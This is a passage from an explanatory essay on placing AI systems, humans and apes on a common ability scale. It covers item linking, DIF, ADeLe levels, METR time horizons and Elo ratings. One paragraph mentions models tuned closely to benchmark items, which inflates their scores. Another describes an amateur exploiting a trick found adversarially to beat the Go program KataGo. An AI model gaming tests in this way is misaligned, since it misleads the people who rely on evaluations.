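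Even then, four of the ten runs converged on a second solution that fits the scores equally well. In that solution, the best models are still below the average human on abstract puzzles. The data therefore can't determine whether these models are above or below the average human on such puzzles, or by how much.

AI models also differ in more than one ability. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167).

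### Finding items that behave differently

Linking assumes that a person and a machine of equal ability have the same chance of passing a shared item. When their chances differ, psychometricians say the item shows differential item functioning (DIF), which is a failure of measurement invariance at the level of a single item.

A tester can look for it by estimating the item difficulties separately in each group, shifting one set to match the other as closely as possible, and examining the items that still disagree. Suppose five items have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for people, and −3, −2, −1, 0 and 4 for machines. The first four are one unit easier for the machines, as one would expect if the machines were one unit more able, but the fifth is two units harder. Raising the machine difficulties by one unit makes the first four match and leaves the fifth three units harder for machines.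 The tester can then drop the fifth item from the link or give it a separate difficulty for each group.

Items with differential item functioning (DIF) can be common even when every test-taker is a language model. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) compares items in English with the same items in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of items showed significant DIF across ten languages, and the average shift in difficulty was 1.14 log-odds units. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the figures were 31.8% and 1.50 across six languages. Swahili had the highest rate, at 69% on MMLU and 63% on MGSM.

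For a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty, these shifts changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points across both tests combined, and by about 38 points on the items with significant DIF. Some of this may come from poor translations or from models having read little Swahili. But the items had the same content and the test-takers were the same kind of system, so there is little reason to assume that the shifts between humans and machines would be smaller.

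Direct comparisons with people come mainly from researchers who want to test exam questions on language models instead of pupils. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews this work and finds that a model may rank items correctly by difficulty but still estimate the difficulties badly. In one case the root-mean-square error was 1.90 units, on items whose difficulties for people ranged from −2 to 2. Giving every item a difficulty of 0 would have produced an error of only about 1.15 if those difficulties were evenly spread.

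Part of such an error may be harmless, since linking removes any shift that is the same for all items. The same review mentions that ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a Brazilian national exam. A uniform underestimate could mean that the models were more able than the pupils. The review also mentions a 2024 study by Joy He-Yueya and colleagues, who found that smaller models sometimes matched people better than larger ones. If that holds more widely, better models may be harder to link to people.

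The main limit of DIF analysis is that it can't detect a shift that affects every item equally. If a machine was trained on close copies of all the items, they all become easier for it, so no item stands out and the analysis counts the whole advantage as ability. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks than other developers do. The index may therefore understate how far these models are behind. To detect such an advantage, a tester needs new items that no model could have been trained on.

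Neither Epoch AI's index nor the version with human tiers can be checked item by item, because both use one overall score per benchmark. A human and a model that both score 60% may have answered quite different questions correctly, as people and Claude 3 Opus did on the visual puzzles. Researchers who link human and AI scores should collect and publish individual answers from both.

### A score assumes a theory of capability

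Jo and Wilson, two computer scientists at MIT, object more generally that treating a benchmark score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what capability is. They argue that evaluators should state and defend that theory. For example, evaluators who report a plain percentage assume that every question is equally informative, while those who use the item response model assume that one or a few continuous abilities produce the answers.

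Their alternatives include cognitive diagnostic models, in which a subject either has or lacks each of a list of skills. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires both addition and subtraction. In one such model, a subject with both skills succeeds except for an occasional slip, and anyone missing either skill succeeds only by guessing. If machine intelligence is like this, an item response program will still produce an ability estimate for every AI model, but the distances between those estimates, and therefore the gap ratio, will depend partly on how many items the test has for each skill.

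All these theories come from the study of people and treat errors as random once one allows for ability. Jo and Wilson say that AI systems break this assumption systematically. Rewording a question, changing the format or adding a distracting detail can change a model's answers in a consistent direction. They represent this by adding terms to the score:

score = ability on the item + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

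A benchmark usually has one wording for each question, so a tester can't separate the effect of the wording from the ability being measured. Adding more questions may not help if they are all worded in the same style. The tester would need several natural wordings of each question, and would still have to assume that their effects average out to zero.

This objection doesn't rule out the item response model. A tester can compare the model's predictions for new items with those of a rival theory, much as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compared a model with four abilities to a model with one. But this kind of test can't rule out Lord's transformation, because the transformation leaves every prediction unchanged.

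### Items that everyone passes or fails

A link to apes would need items that both apes and some other subjects sometimes pass. The benchmarks in the index are unsuitable because apes can't read the questions. The Primate Cognition Test Battery uses the same items for apes and small children, so a tester could try to build a chain from apes to toddlers, then to older children, adults and machines. Schools already link tests for different year groups in this way.

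Errors build up along such a chain. If each of the four links has an independent standard error of 0.3 units, the standard error of the whole chain is 0.6. A more serious problem is that the test content changes along the chain, from finding hidden food to answering written questions. Each link might fit well even if the two ends of the chain measure different abilities.

At the top of the scale, people would have to write or at least check items that a superintelligence sometimes fails. Human adults don't need to pass these items, because weaker machines can provide the link, as older AI models do in Epoch AI's index. Once a machine passes nearly every item, each additional item adds little information about its ability. With 100 items of slope 1, the standard error of an ability is about 0.2 units if the subject passes half of them, 1.0 if its true success rate is 99%, and 3.2 if it is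 99.9%.

*A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the effect with a deliberately simple model of the ECI. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark places a system at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, while a score of 95% places it at 176, give or take 4. Epoch AI already lists a best score of 100% on the newer version of that tier.

Items that everyone fails are no better for linking scores. If no subject has ever solved a problem, raising its estimated difficulty always improves the statistical model's fit, so the estimate has no upper limit. When a machine solves the problem, the tester learns that it has passed something no earlier subject could, but not how much its ability exceeds theirs.

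When calculating the index, Epoch AI's software treats 100% as 99.9% and 0% as 0.1%, because the probability distribution it uses for scores can't produce exactly 0% or 100%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If the software treated 100% as 99.99% instead, a perfect score would correspond to a capability 44 points above it. For most models, other scores reduce the effect of this choice, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that it still matters.

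Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. That rule would exclude both an ape that scored 0% on all 41 benchmarks and a superintelligence that scored 100% on them. Without the rule, the distance between the two on the scale would depend largely on where the software cut off the scores.

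## Extending human units beyond the human range

A score on an index such as Epoch AI's means little to anyone who doesn't know the other scores on it. Some researchers therefore measure a task's difficulty in human terms, such as how few people can do it or how long it takes them. Both units are easy to understand and seem to have no upper limit, since one can always imagine a task that fewer people can do or that takes them longer.

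### How rare success is

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a set of test questions rated on 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five are areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and its "volume", which reflects how long a competent person needs to read and answer it. A rubric for each demand describes levels from 0 (none) to 5 (very high) and gives three example questions per level. For example, a question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

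GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 AI benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample, and GPT-4o agreed well with their consensus. The researchers measure an AI system's ability in one dimension using only the questions where no other demand has a higher level. The system's score is the level at which its fitted success curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences. As with difficulty in bits, the levels don't depend on which systems take the test, so adding new systems doesn't change the scores of old ones.

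The researchers wanted a level to mean the same thing in every dimension. They began with knowledge, where levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. Using education statistics, they estimated that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question of level l, and they adopted this as a rule of thumb for all 18 dimensions. By this rule, nearly everyone can answer a level 1 question, about one person in 100 a level 3 question, and about one in 10,000 a level 5 question.

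The paper restates the rule by defining a question's level as the highest l for which at least 95% of random samples of 10^l people include someone who answers correctly. "Highest" must be a mistake for "lowest", because a larger sample is always more likely to include such a person. With that correction, between about 0.3% and 3% of people can answer a level 3 question, which fits the figure of one in 100.

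### Calibrating the levels against the world population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked the tenfold rule against people's results on five sets of questions:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, supplied 64 questions from its 2009 survey.
- TIMSS tests mathematics and science at about ages 9 and 13 in dozens of countries.
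- ICAR is a free test of reasoning. Most of the nearly 97,000 people in its original sample were students, and about three-quarters lived in the United States.
- UK Biobank gave 13 reasoning questions, with a two-minute limit, to 168,415 British adults aged 40 to 69.
- ReliabilityBench has 401 questions that 189 residents of Britain and the United States answered.

None of these groups resembles the population of the world, which includes babies and people with dementia. The researchers therefore used five language models to estimate what percentage of all people would answer each question correctly, allowing for age, health, schooling and forgetting. Each prompt contained a question, a description of the people who had attempted it, and their success rate. In one PISA question, for example, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded.

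Nobody knows the true percentages for the world, so the researchers tested the method on a smaller step, from a subgroup to the full sample. They gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or one country's pupils, and asked for the rate in the full sample. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 on TIMSS. Assuming that the full sample does as well as the subgroup gives average errors of about 7 and 13 points. The models' adjustments therefore helped on ICAR, but on TIMSS three of the five models did worse than this assumption.

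The TIMSS results also depended on the country. The models' predictions correlated with the true rates at about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but at about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious weakness in a method for estimating how the whole world would do, and the researchers could not check any extrapolation as large as the one from these samples to the world.

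They then compared the estimated rarity of success with the ADeLe levels. For each dimension, they fitted a straight line and calculated a base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. If the tenfold rule were right, every base would be 10.

| Dimension | Base | Factors of ten per level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | 31.95 | 1.50 |
| Attention | 17.19 | 1.24 |
| Metacognition | 6.70 | 0.83 |
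| Knowledge | 5.08 | 0.71 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 0.24 |
| Comprehension | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 0.10 |

Going up three levels makes success about 33,000 times rarer for volume but only about 4 times rarer for comprehension. Within one dimension, a constant base only changes the unit, which cancels in the gap ratio. But unequal bases can affect the gap ratio when we average dimensions. Suppose an ape, a human and a superintelligence are at levels 1, 2 and 5 for volume and 1, 4 and 5 for comprehension. Averaging the levels gives two equal gaps and a gap ratio of 1. If we first convert the levels to factors of ten, the ape-to-human gaps add up to 2.1 and the human-to-superintelligence gaps to 4.7, so the ratio is about 2.2.

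Guessing may explain some of the low bases. On a four-option multiple-choice question, about a quarter of people succeed by guessing, however hard the question is. Many of the reasoning questions were multiple-choice, which could make hard levels look easier than they are. The straight lines also fit some dimensions poorly. If the true base changes from level to level, the gap ratio is uncertain even within one dimension.

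### Where rarity runs out

Romero and his colleagues define the calibrated level of a question as L = −log(p), where p is the share of the world population that would succeed. With logarithms to base 10, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. There are about 8.3 billion people, so a question that only one of them can answer is at level 9.9. If nobody can answer a question, p is zero and the level is infinite.

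A machine at level 12 would have to solve problems that only one person in a trillion could solve, and there aren't a trillion people. Placing it there requires assuming how rare abilities would be in an imaginary larger population, as IQ scores above 195 do. The level beyond which there are too few people depends on the base. It is 6.6 with a base of 32 and about 49 with a base of 1.6.

Even a very large study provides direct evidence for only the lower half of the range, and the upper half relies on extrapolation. If none of the 168,415 people in the UK Biobank sample had solved a question, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 56,000 similar people could solve it, which corresponds to level 4.7.

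The rarity of an ability also changes when the population changes. If one person in ten can read, a simple reading question is at level 1. If schooling raises that to nine in ten, the same question falls to level 0.05, although it is no easier for a machine.

Even inside the human range, equal steps in rarity need not be equal steps in ability. If ability follows a bell curve, the top one in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000 people begin at 1.28, 2.33 and 3.09 standard deviations above the average. Each step is a tenfold increase in rarity, but the second is only about 0.73 times as large as the first in standard deviations.

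Zhou and colleagues claim that ADeLe has ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice the demand of level 3. Under their rule, questions at these levels correspond to one person in 100,000 and one in 100. The later formula puts the same questions at levels 5 and 2, which makes the higher level 2.5 times the lower. The levels are three apart in both cases, so the choice of zero affects their ratio but not their difference.

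Rarity works even worse for apes. ADeLe's questions are all written, so an ape can't attempt them. A tester could instead measure how many people succeed at the tasks used in ape experiments, but nearly all adults would succeed, so these tasks would all be very close to level 0. If people differ along one dimension, half the population can do what the median person just manages, which puts that person at level 0.3. The human–ape gap therefore can't exceed 0.3, while the best person in the world is 9.6 levels above the median. A machine that only equalled that person would have a gap ratio of at least 32. This bound comes from counting people, so it would be the same however clever apes were.

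Using log-odds would leave more room at the bottom of the scale. A task that 99.9% of people can do would be at −3 instead of just above 0. But the people who fail such a task are mostly babies or very ill, and their number is a poor measure of how hard the task is for an ape.

### How long a task takes

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the time people need for the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the unit, the 50% time horizon. A system with a two-hour horizon should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The AI usually finishes several times faster.

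METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people and the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their times, counting only the successful attempts. It then gives each AI system six attempts at every task and fits a curve:

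log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, α is higher for more able systems, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. This is an item response model with human time in place of estimated difficulty. The log-odds are zero when log₂(t) = α/β, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For example, if α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, but the 80% horizon is only about 26 minutes.

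*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimates rose from 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and there were few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

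METR published newer results in November 2026 under a title describing AI capabilities as "harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that AI systems are weaker at tasks requiring judgment. The systems designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

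### Minutes and steps of ability

Minutes form a ratio scale, since zero minutes means no time at all. But as with puzzles solved per hour, a system with a one-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have twice the ability of one with a half-hour horizon, nor is each extra hour necessarily an equal gain in ability.

METR's graph has a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling is the same distance. Its earlier estimate for GPT-4, from 2023, was 4 minutes. Suppose GPT-4 stands in for the ape, GPT-5 for the human and Opus 4.6 for the superintelligence. In minutes, the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 is about 3.1 times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In doublings, the upper gap is 2 and the lower gap is 5.5, so the ratio is about 0.36. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone allows ratios from 0.7 to 21 in minutes, and from 0.13 to 0.81 in doublings.

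In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, replacing log₂(t), where t is the human time, with a flexible curve that can rise or stay level but not fall. The curve rises fairly steadily at most task lengths but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes them 4.

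Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's graph, three systems with these horizons are equally spaced, so their gap ratio (the second gap divided by the first) is 1. If the first step were only a quarter as hard as the second, the ratio would be 4.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curve by testing its predictions on groups of tasks they had left out. On all 12 measures, both of their statistical models had better average scores than the straight-line version. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new method made little difference for the strongest systems.

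They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. Once shifted and rescaled, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published values on the logarithmic axis. METR's graph may therefore be a better picture of relative ability than of time horizons. But equal steps in ability here are still equal steps in log-odds, a convention of item response models.

The time a task takes people also predicts only roughly how hard it is for an AI system. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. People can spend that time typing, reading or waiting for a program to run, which may not be hard for an AI system.

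### Which tasks and which people

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. METR had itself listed ways the tasks differ from real work. For example, they involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the horizon for 80% success on OpenAI's internal research grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's graph predict.

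These objections mainly concern what a horizon implies about jobs and future progress, but they also matter for a common scale, because a different set of tasks gives different distances on the scale. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian note that on video understanding, the time a task took humans hardly predicted whether AI would succeed, so a horizon there would mean very little.

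A task's length also depends on who is timed. METR's professionals, like new employees, knew little about the particular project, so someone familiar with it might need far less time. A person with no training might never finish, which would leave the task without a length. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get usable timings even from its professionals and used a time supplied by an expert instead.

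### Where human time runs out

The longest tasks in METR's earlier set take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship between time and difficulty could flatten or steepen beyond that, and no analysis of shorter tasks would reveal the change. A tester would need several people to spend weeks or months on each new task to get a reliable average.

A working life of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, which is about 12 doublings above 16 hours. At the recent pace of METR's original graph, one doubling every four months, an AI system would cover that range in about four years. Teams can do tasks that are too long for one person, but adding up their hours isn't straightforward. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could divide them up. A task that nobody can do, alone or in a team, has no human completion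 time. Years of failed attempts give only a lower limit on how long it would take, if people could ever finish it.

To extend the scale below the human range, a tester would have to time people on the tasks used in ape experiments, because an ape can't attempt a software task. An adult might need two seconds to point to the cup hiding a reward, whether the experimenter had moved the cup once or several times. The times would mostly measure how fast people see and move, even if several moves made the task much harder for an ape.

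Humans have no fixed place on the scale. METR sets a task's length using only people's successful attempts, and a person with unlimited time might eventually finish very long tasks. Fitting the same curve to people's successes and failures would give them a horizon, but it would depend on how long they were allowed to try. Their horizon might be about 8 hours with a limit of one working day, and about 40 hours with a limit of one working week. A machine with a horizon of 16 hours would be above humans in the first case and below them in the second.

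## Rating players above the best humans

A scale based on how long people take on a task, or how few of them succeed, works only if some people can do the task. In a competitive game the opponent sets the difficulty, so machines can test one another at a level no person reaches. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that once programs have trained far beyond human level by playing themselves, testers can really only evaluate them against each other. Chess players already had a scale for rating one another, and chess programs now rate well above the world champion on it.

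### The Elo system

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess players around 1960. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers, D, predicts the first player's average score per game against the second:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win is worth 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. A player rated 200 points above her opponent should average 0.76 points per game, which could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The expected score rises to 0.91 with a rating lead of 400 points and 0.99 with a lead of 800.

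This is the success curve in different units, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty. The odds, E/(1 − E), equal 10^(D/400), so each 400-point increase in D multiplies them by ten. One unit of log-odds is about 174 points.

After each game, the ratings change by a simple rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, sets K at 40 for new players, 20 for most others and 10 for anyone who has reached 2,400. Surprising results move ratings the most. If a player rated 1,800 with a K of 20 beats one rated 2,000, he gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, whereas a loss takes away about 5.

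FIDE describes the scale as "arbitrary" in its rules. The zero is a convention, as in the item response model, but a gap ratio is meaningful only if equal differences in rating mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

### A chain from novices to engines

Players 2,800 points apart would have odds of ten million to one, so they could play for a lifetime without the weaker one scoring. Their rating difference can instead be measured through a chain of intermediate players. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) shows that if players meet only their neighbours in a chain, the rating difference between the two ends settles at the sum of the log-odds of the links. Fourteen links of 200 points each would cover the 2,800 points. With 1,000 games per link and no draws, the standard error would be about 13 points for each link and 48 for the whole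 chain.

Participants in an online discussion of how chess ability is spread put Stockfish 15, a leading chess program (or "engine") of 2022, at about 3,620 and Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human, at about 2,850. The gap is 770 points (they said about 600), which gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.988, or odds of 84 to 1. Carlsen has since fallen to 2,804 on the December 2026 list, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*, although he is still the only player above 2,800. With the old estimate for Stockfish, the gap is now 816 points and the odds are about 110 to 1.

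The same participants put the median player near 1,000 and a very weak one near 0. The gap from the median player to Carlsen is then 1,850 points, 1.85 times the gap from the very weak player to the median. One participant preferred to compare odds, which are about 42,000 to 1 for the upper gap and 316 to 1 for the lower, and concluded that the upper gap was more than a hundred times as large. Another objected that two copies of the lower gap, placed end to end above the median player, would reach 3,000 and pass Carlsen. Calling the upper gap a hundred times as large would be odd when the lower one doesn't fit into it twice. The objection is a good reason to use points when drawing gaps on a line, though it still relies on the additive convention.

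Apes don't play chess, but an ape or a mouse touching a screen at random, with illegal moves ignored, would play like a program that picks legal moves at random. The human–ape gap in chess is therefore the gap between a human and a random mover. If the random mover is rated 0 and Stockfish is the superintelligence, the gap ratio is 2.6 for the median player and 0.27 for Carlsen. If the random mover is rated −500, the ratio for the median player falls to 1.7. FIDE publishes no ratings below 1,400, so its list can't be used to choose between these values.

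### Two pools with few games between them

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) notes that Elo ratings are valid only within the pool of players who produced them. FIDE, the United States federation and the website Lichess use different starting ratings and update rules, so a rating of 2,000 on one list may not mean the same as 2,000 on another. Chess ratings have also inflated since the 1970s, so the same rating can represent different levels of skill in different years.

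People and engines rarely play each other. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, analysed about 20 million games between people and 1.7 million between engines, but his dataset has no category for games between a person and an engine. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change how well the ratings predict the games in such data.

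The few games that connect the pools therefore determine the whole rating gap between them. Suppose the only link is a 20-game match in which the human draws two games and loses the rest. His score of 1 out of 20 puts the engine 511 points above him. With one more draw the gap would be 436 points, and with one fewer it would be 636. Every other engine's rating would move by the same amount.

The result also depends on the assumed curve. FIDE's table is close to Elo's formula for small rating gaps but not for large ones. A player who scores 99% is 677 points ahead by the table and 798 by the formula. The table counts any lead above 735 points as an expected score of 1.00, so if Stockfish were on FIDE's list and beat Carlsen, neither rating would change.

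For players rated below 2,650, FIDE also treats any rating difference of more than 400 points as exactly 400. This rule used to cover the strongest grandmasters too. According to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, a grandmaster could always gain at least 0.8 points from beating a much weaker player, even one 750 points below him. Since October 2025, FIDE has counted the full difference for players rated 2,650 and above, about 70 people. For faster forms of chess, FIDE (2024) drafted a rule that would leave a game unrated if the gap is 600 points or more and one player is above 2,600. These rules may make sense for tournaments, but games between players with very different ratings are the only direct check on a long chain.

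### Draws and perfect play

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. In that case, a superintelligence can win only when its opponent makes a mistake. Suppose today's best engine could draw at least nine games out of ten against any opponent. No machine, however intelligent, could then average more than 0.55 per game against it or be rated more than 35 points above it. In noughts and crosses the limit is lower, because a child who knows the game can draw every time against any opponent.

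Draws can hide a consistent advantage even when play is far from perfect. If one engine wins 4 games out of 100 against another and draws the rest, its rating lead is only 14 points. Leaving out the draws would make the lead infinite. Ismail notes that elite players prepare with engines and know their top moves, so these moves often lead to draws. Testers could reduce draws by starting games from unbalanced positions or with the stronger side missing a piece, but they would then be rating a slightly different game.

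Ismail's own scale combines the result of the game with an engine's estimate of how much the player loses with each move. He sets the average human score at 100 with a standard deviation of 15, as for IQ. Carlsen scores 161 in world championship games. Stockfish scores 172 across all its versions, and its best version scores 178. The gap between Stockfish and Carlsen is therefore 0.18 to 0.28 times the gap between Carlsen and the average player, compared with 0.42 times in the Elo figures from the online discussion.

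The two scales use different populations and formulas, so they needn't agree. Ismail's method also works less well for players stronger than the engine evaluating them. Stockfish's best version has an average loss of −0.29 points per game, meaning its supposed mistakes improved its results. Ismail concludes that the top engines are better than the engines evaluating them.

### Cycles

A single rating can't describe a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one of the others and loses to the third. Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle of this kind among three Go programs. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other using a policy network, which suggests moves. The third was an older program called Zen. The table compares the three programs' results with predictions from Elo ratings the researchers fitted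 to eight programs.

| First program | Second program | First program's actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value network | Policy network | 70% | 41% |
| Policy network | Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen | Value network | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and the distances between ratings are even less reliable than their order. In their direct games, Zen comes out 70 points above the value network. But the value network is 147 points above the policy network, which beat Zen every time. Even if we count that 100% win rate as 99%, comparing the two through the policy network puts the value network 945 points above Zen.

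Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever the log-odds fail to add up, the ratings depend on who plays whom, even after unlimited games. They also say that the ratings may never settle if organisers keep choosing opponents by current rating, which is common.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains that entering several similar players can also distort the ratings. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, adding ten copies of scissors to the tournament would put rock at the top, although rock still loses to paper. Engine pools are vulnerable to this problem because they often contain many versions of the same program.

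Cycles seem to be less common among the strongest players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares the structure of real games to a spinning top. Height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling, which is greatest in the middle. The paper proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but the proof uses artificial strategies in which each player signals an identification number with its early moves, reads its opponent's, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a fixed table. The researchers also sampled about 1,000 programs per game that play in more ordinary ways, and found the same shape in several real games.

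Sanjaya and colleagues also found cycles in human chess, using over a billion game records. Cycling peaked among players rated about 1,300 to 1,700. This makes comparing champions with engines slightly easier, but any chain of comparisons from novices to champions has to pass through that range.

A program can also be far above human level and still lose to a weak opponent. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing itself, was rated 5,185 in 2017. The version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier was rated 3,739. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against that version, which sets only a lower limit on the gap, so the 1,446-point difference depends on other programs rated between the two.

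KataGo, a later program, is also much stronger than the best humans under normal conditions, but in 2023 it lost 14 of 15 games to an amateur, Kellin Pelrine. On its own, this result would put his rating about 460 points above KataGo's. He used a trick that researchers had found by training another program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, and ordinary amateurs can beat that program. KataGo's rating is based on games against its usual opponents, so it may not predict results against someone who has studied its weaknesses.

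### Transitive but not additive

A transitive game has no cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. For rating differences to be meaningful, the log-odds must also be additive, so that A's log-odds of beating C equal A's log-odds of beating B plus B's log-odds of beating C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can put players in the wrong order when this condition fails.

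In an example of this kind, Ann beats both Bob and Carl 55% of the time, and Bob beats Carl 95% of the time. There is no cycle, and Ann is the strongest. But if everyone plays everyone else equally often, Ann scores 1.10 points per round and Bob scores 1.40. The fitted ratings follow these totals, so Bob ends up 77 Elo points above Ann. Elo then predicts that he will beat her 61% of the time, although he wins only 45%.

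Bertrand and colleagues give each player a second number, for consistency, which is similar to an item's slope in item response theory. In a transitive game, the log-odds of winning equal the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistency. Ann is strong but inconsistent, so she barely beats even Carl. This model predicted unseen results better than Elo across a range of games, which suggests that many of them aren't additive. But with the second number, a given difference in strength no longer corresponds to a fixed expected score.

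Bertrand and colleagues also analysed 4.7 million chess games from Lichess. Using their model, they found no cycles among pairs of players with more than 80 games against each other. StarCraft, a computer strategy game, looked less orderly. These chess players were all rated at least 2,200, so the result supports an order of strength only among good players. Bertrand and colleagues note that low-ranked and high-ranked players seldom meet on Lichess, so the data can't show whether the log-odds add up over the whole range from novices to champions.

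Even the choice of what counts as one game affects additivity. Suppose single games fit Elo perfectly and three players have ratings of 0, 200 and 600. If they play best-of-three matches, the stronger player wins more often, so the gaps between neighbouring players grow from 200 and 400 points to 308 and 649. These add up to 957, but the gap measured from matches between the first and third players is 1,023. Single games and best-of-three matches therefore can't both be additive, although they test the same skill.

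### What one game says about intelligence

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out that an Elo rating contains no information about the task itself. It predicts results between players of one game. Stockfish's lead over Carlsen shows that machines can be far better than people at chess, but Stockfish can't do anything else. The size of the lead also depends on features of chess that have nothing to do with intelligence. If a coin toss decided half of all games, even a player who won all the others would average only 0.75 points per game, and no lead could exceed 191 Elo points.

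Elo ratings also rank language models, usually from people's votes on which of two answers is better. These ratings can keep rising after the models overtake their judges, but they measure what the judges prefer. If people can't tell a brilliant proof from a good one, they will split their votes and the ratings won't reflect the difference.

Using many games would cover more abilities, but someone has to weight them. One method ranks the players in each game and combines the rankings as if they were votes, which gives an overall order but doesn't show how far apart the players are. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which imagines a contest where one side picks a player to get a high score and the other picks a game to keep the score low. The weights come from the two sides' best strategies, so adding copies of a game or a player makes no difference. When they applied it to Atari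 video games in 2018, humans tied with the best programs of the time, although some researchers had described those programs as better than human. Nash averaging reduces the designer's influence on the weights, but the designer still chooses which games to include.

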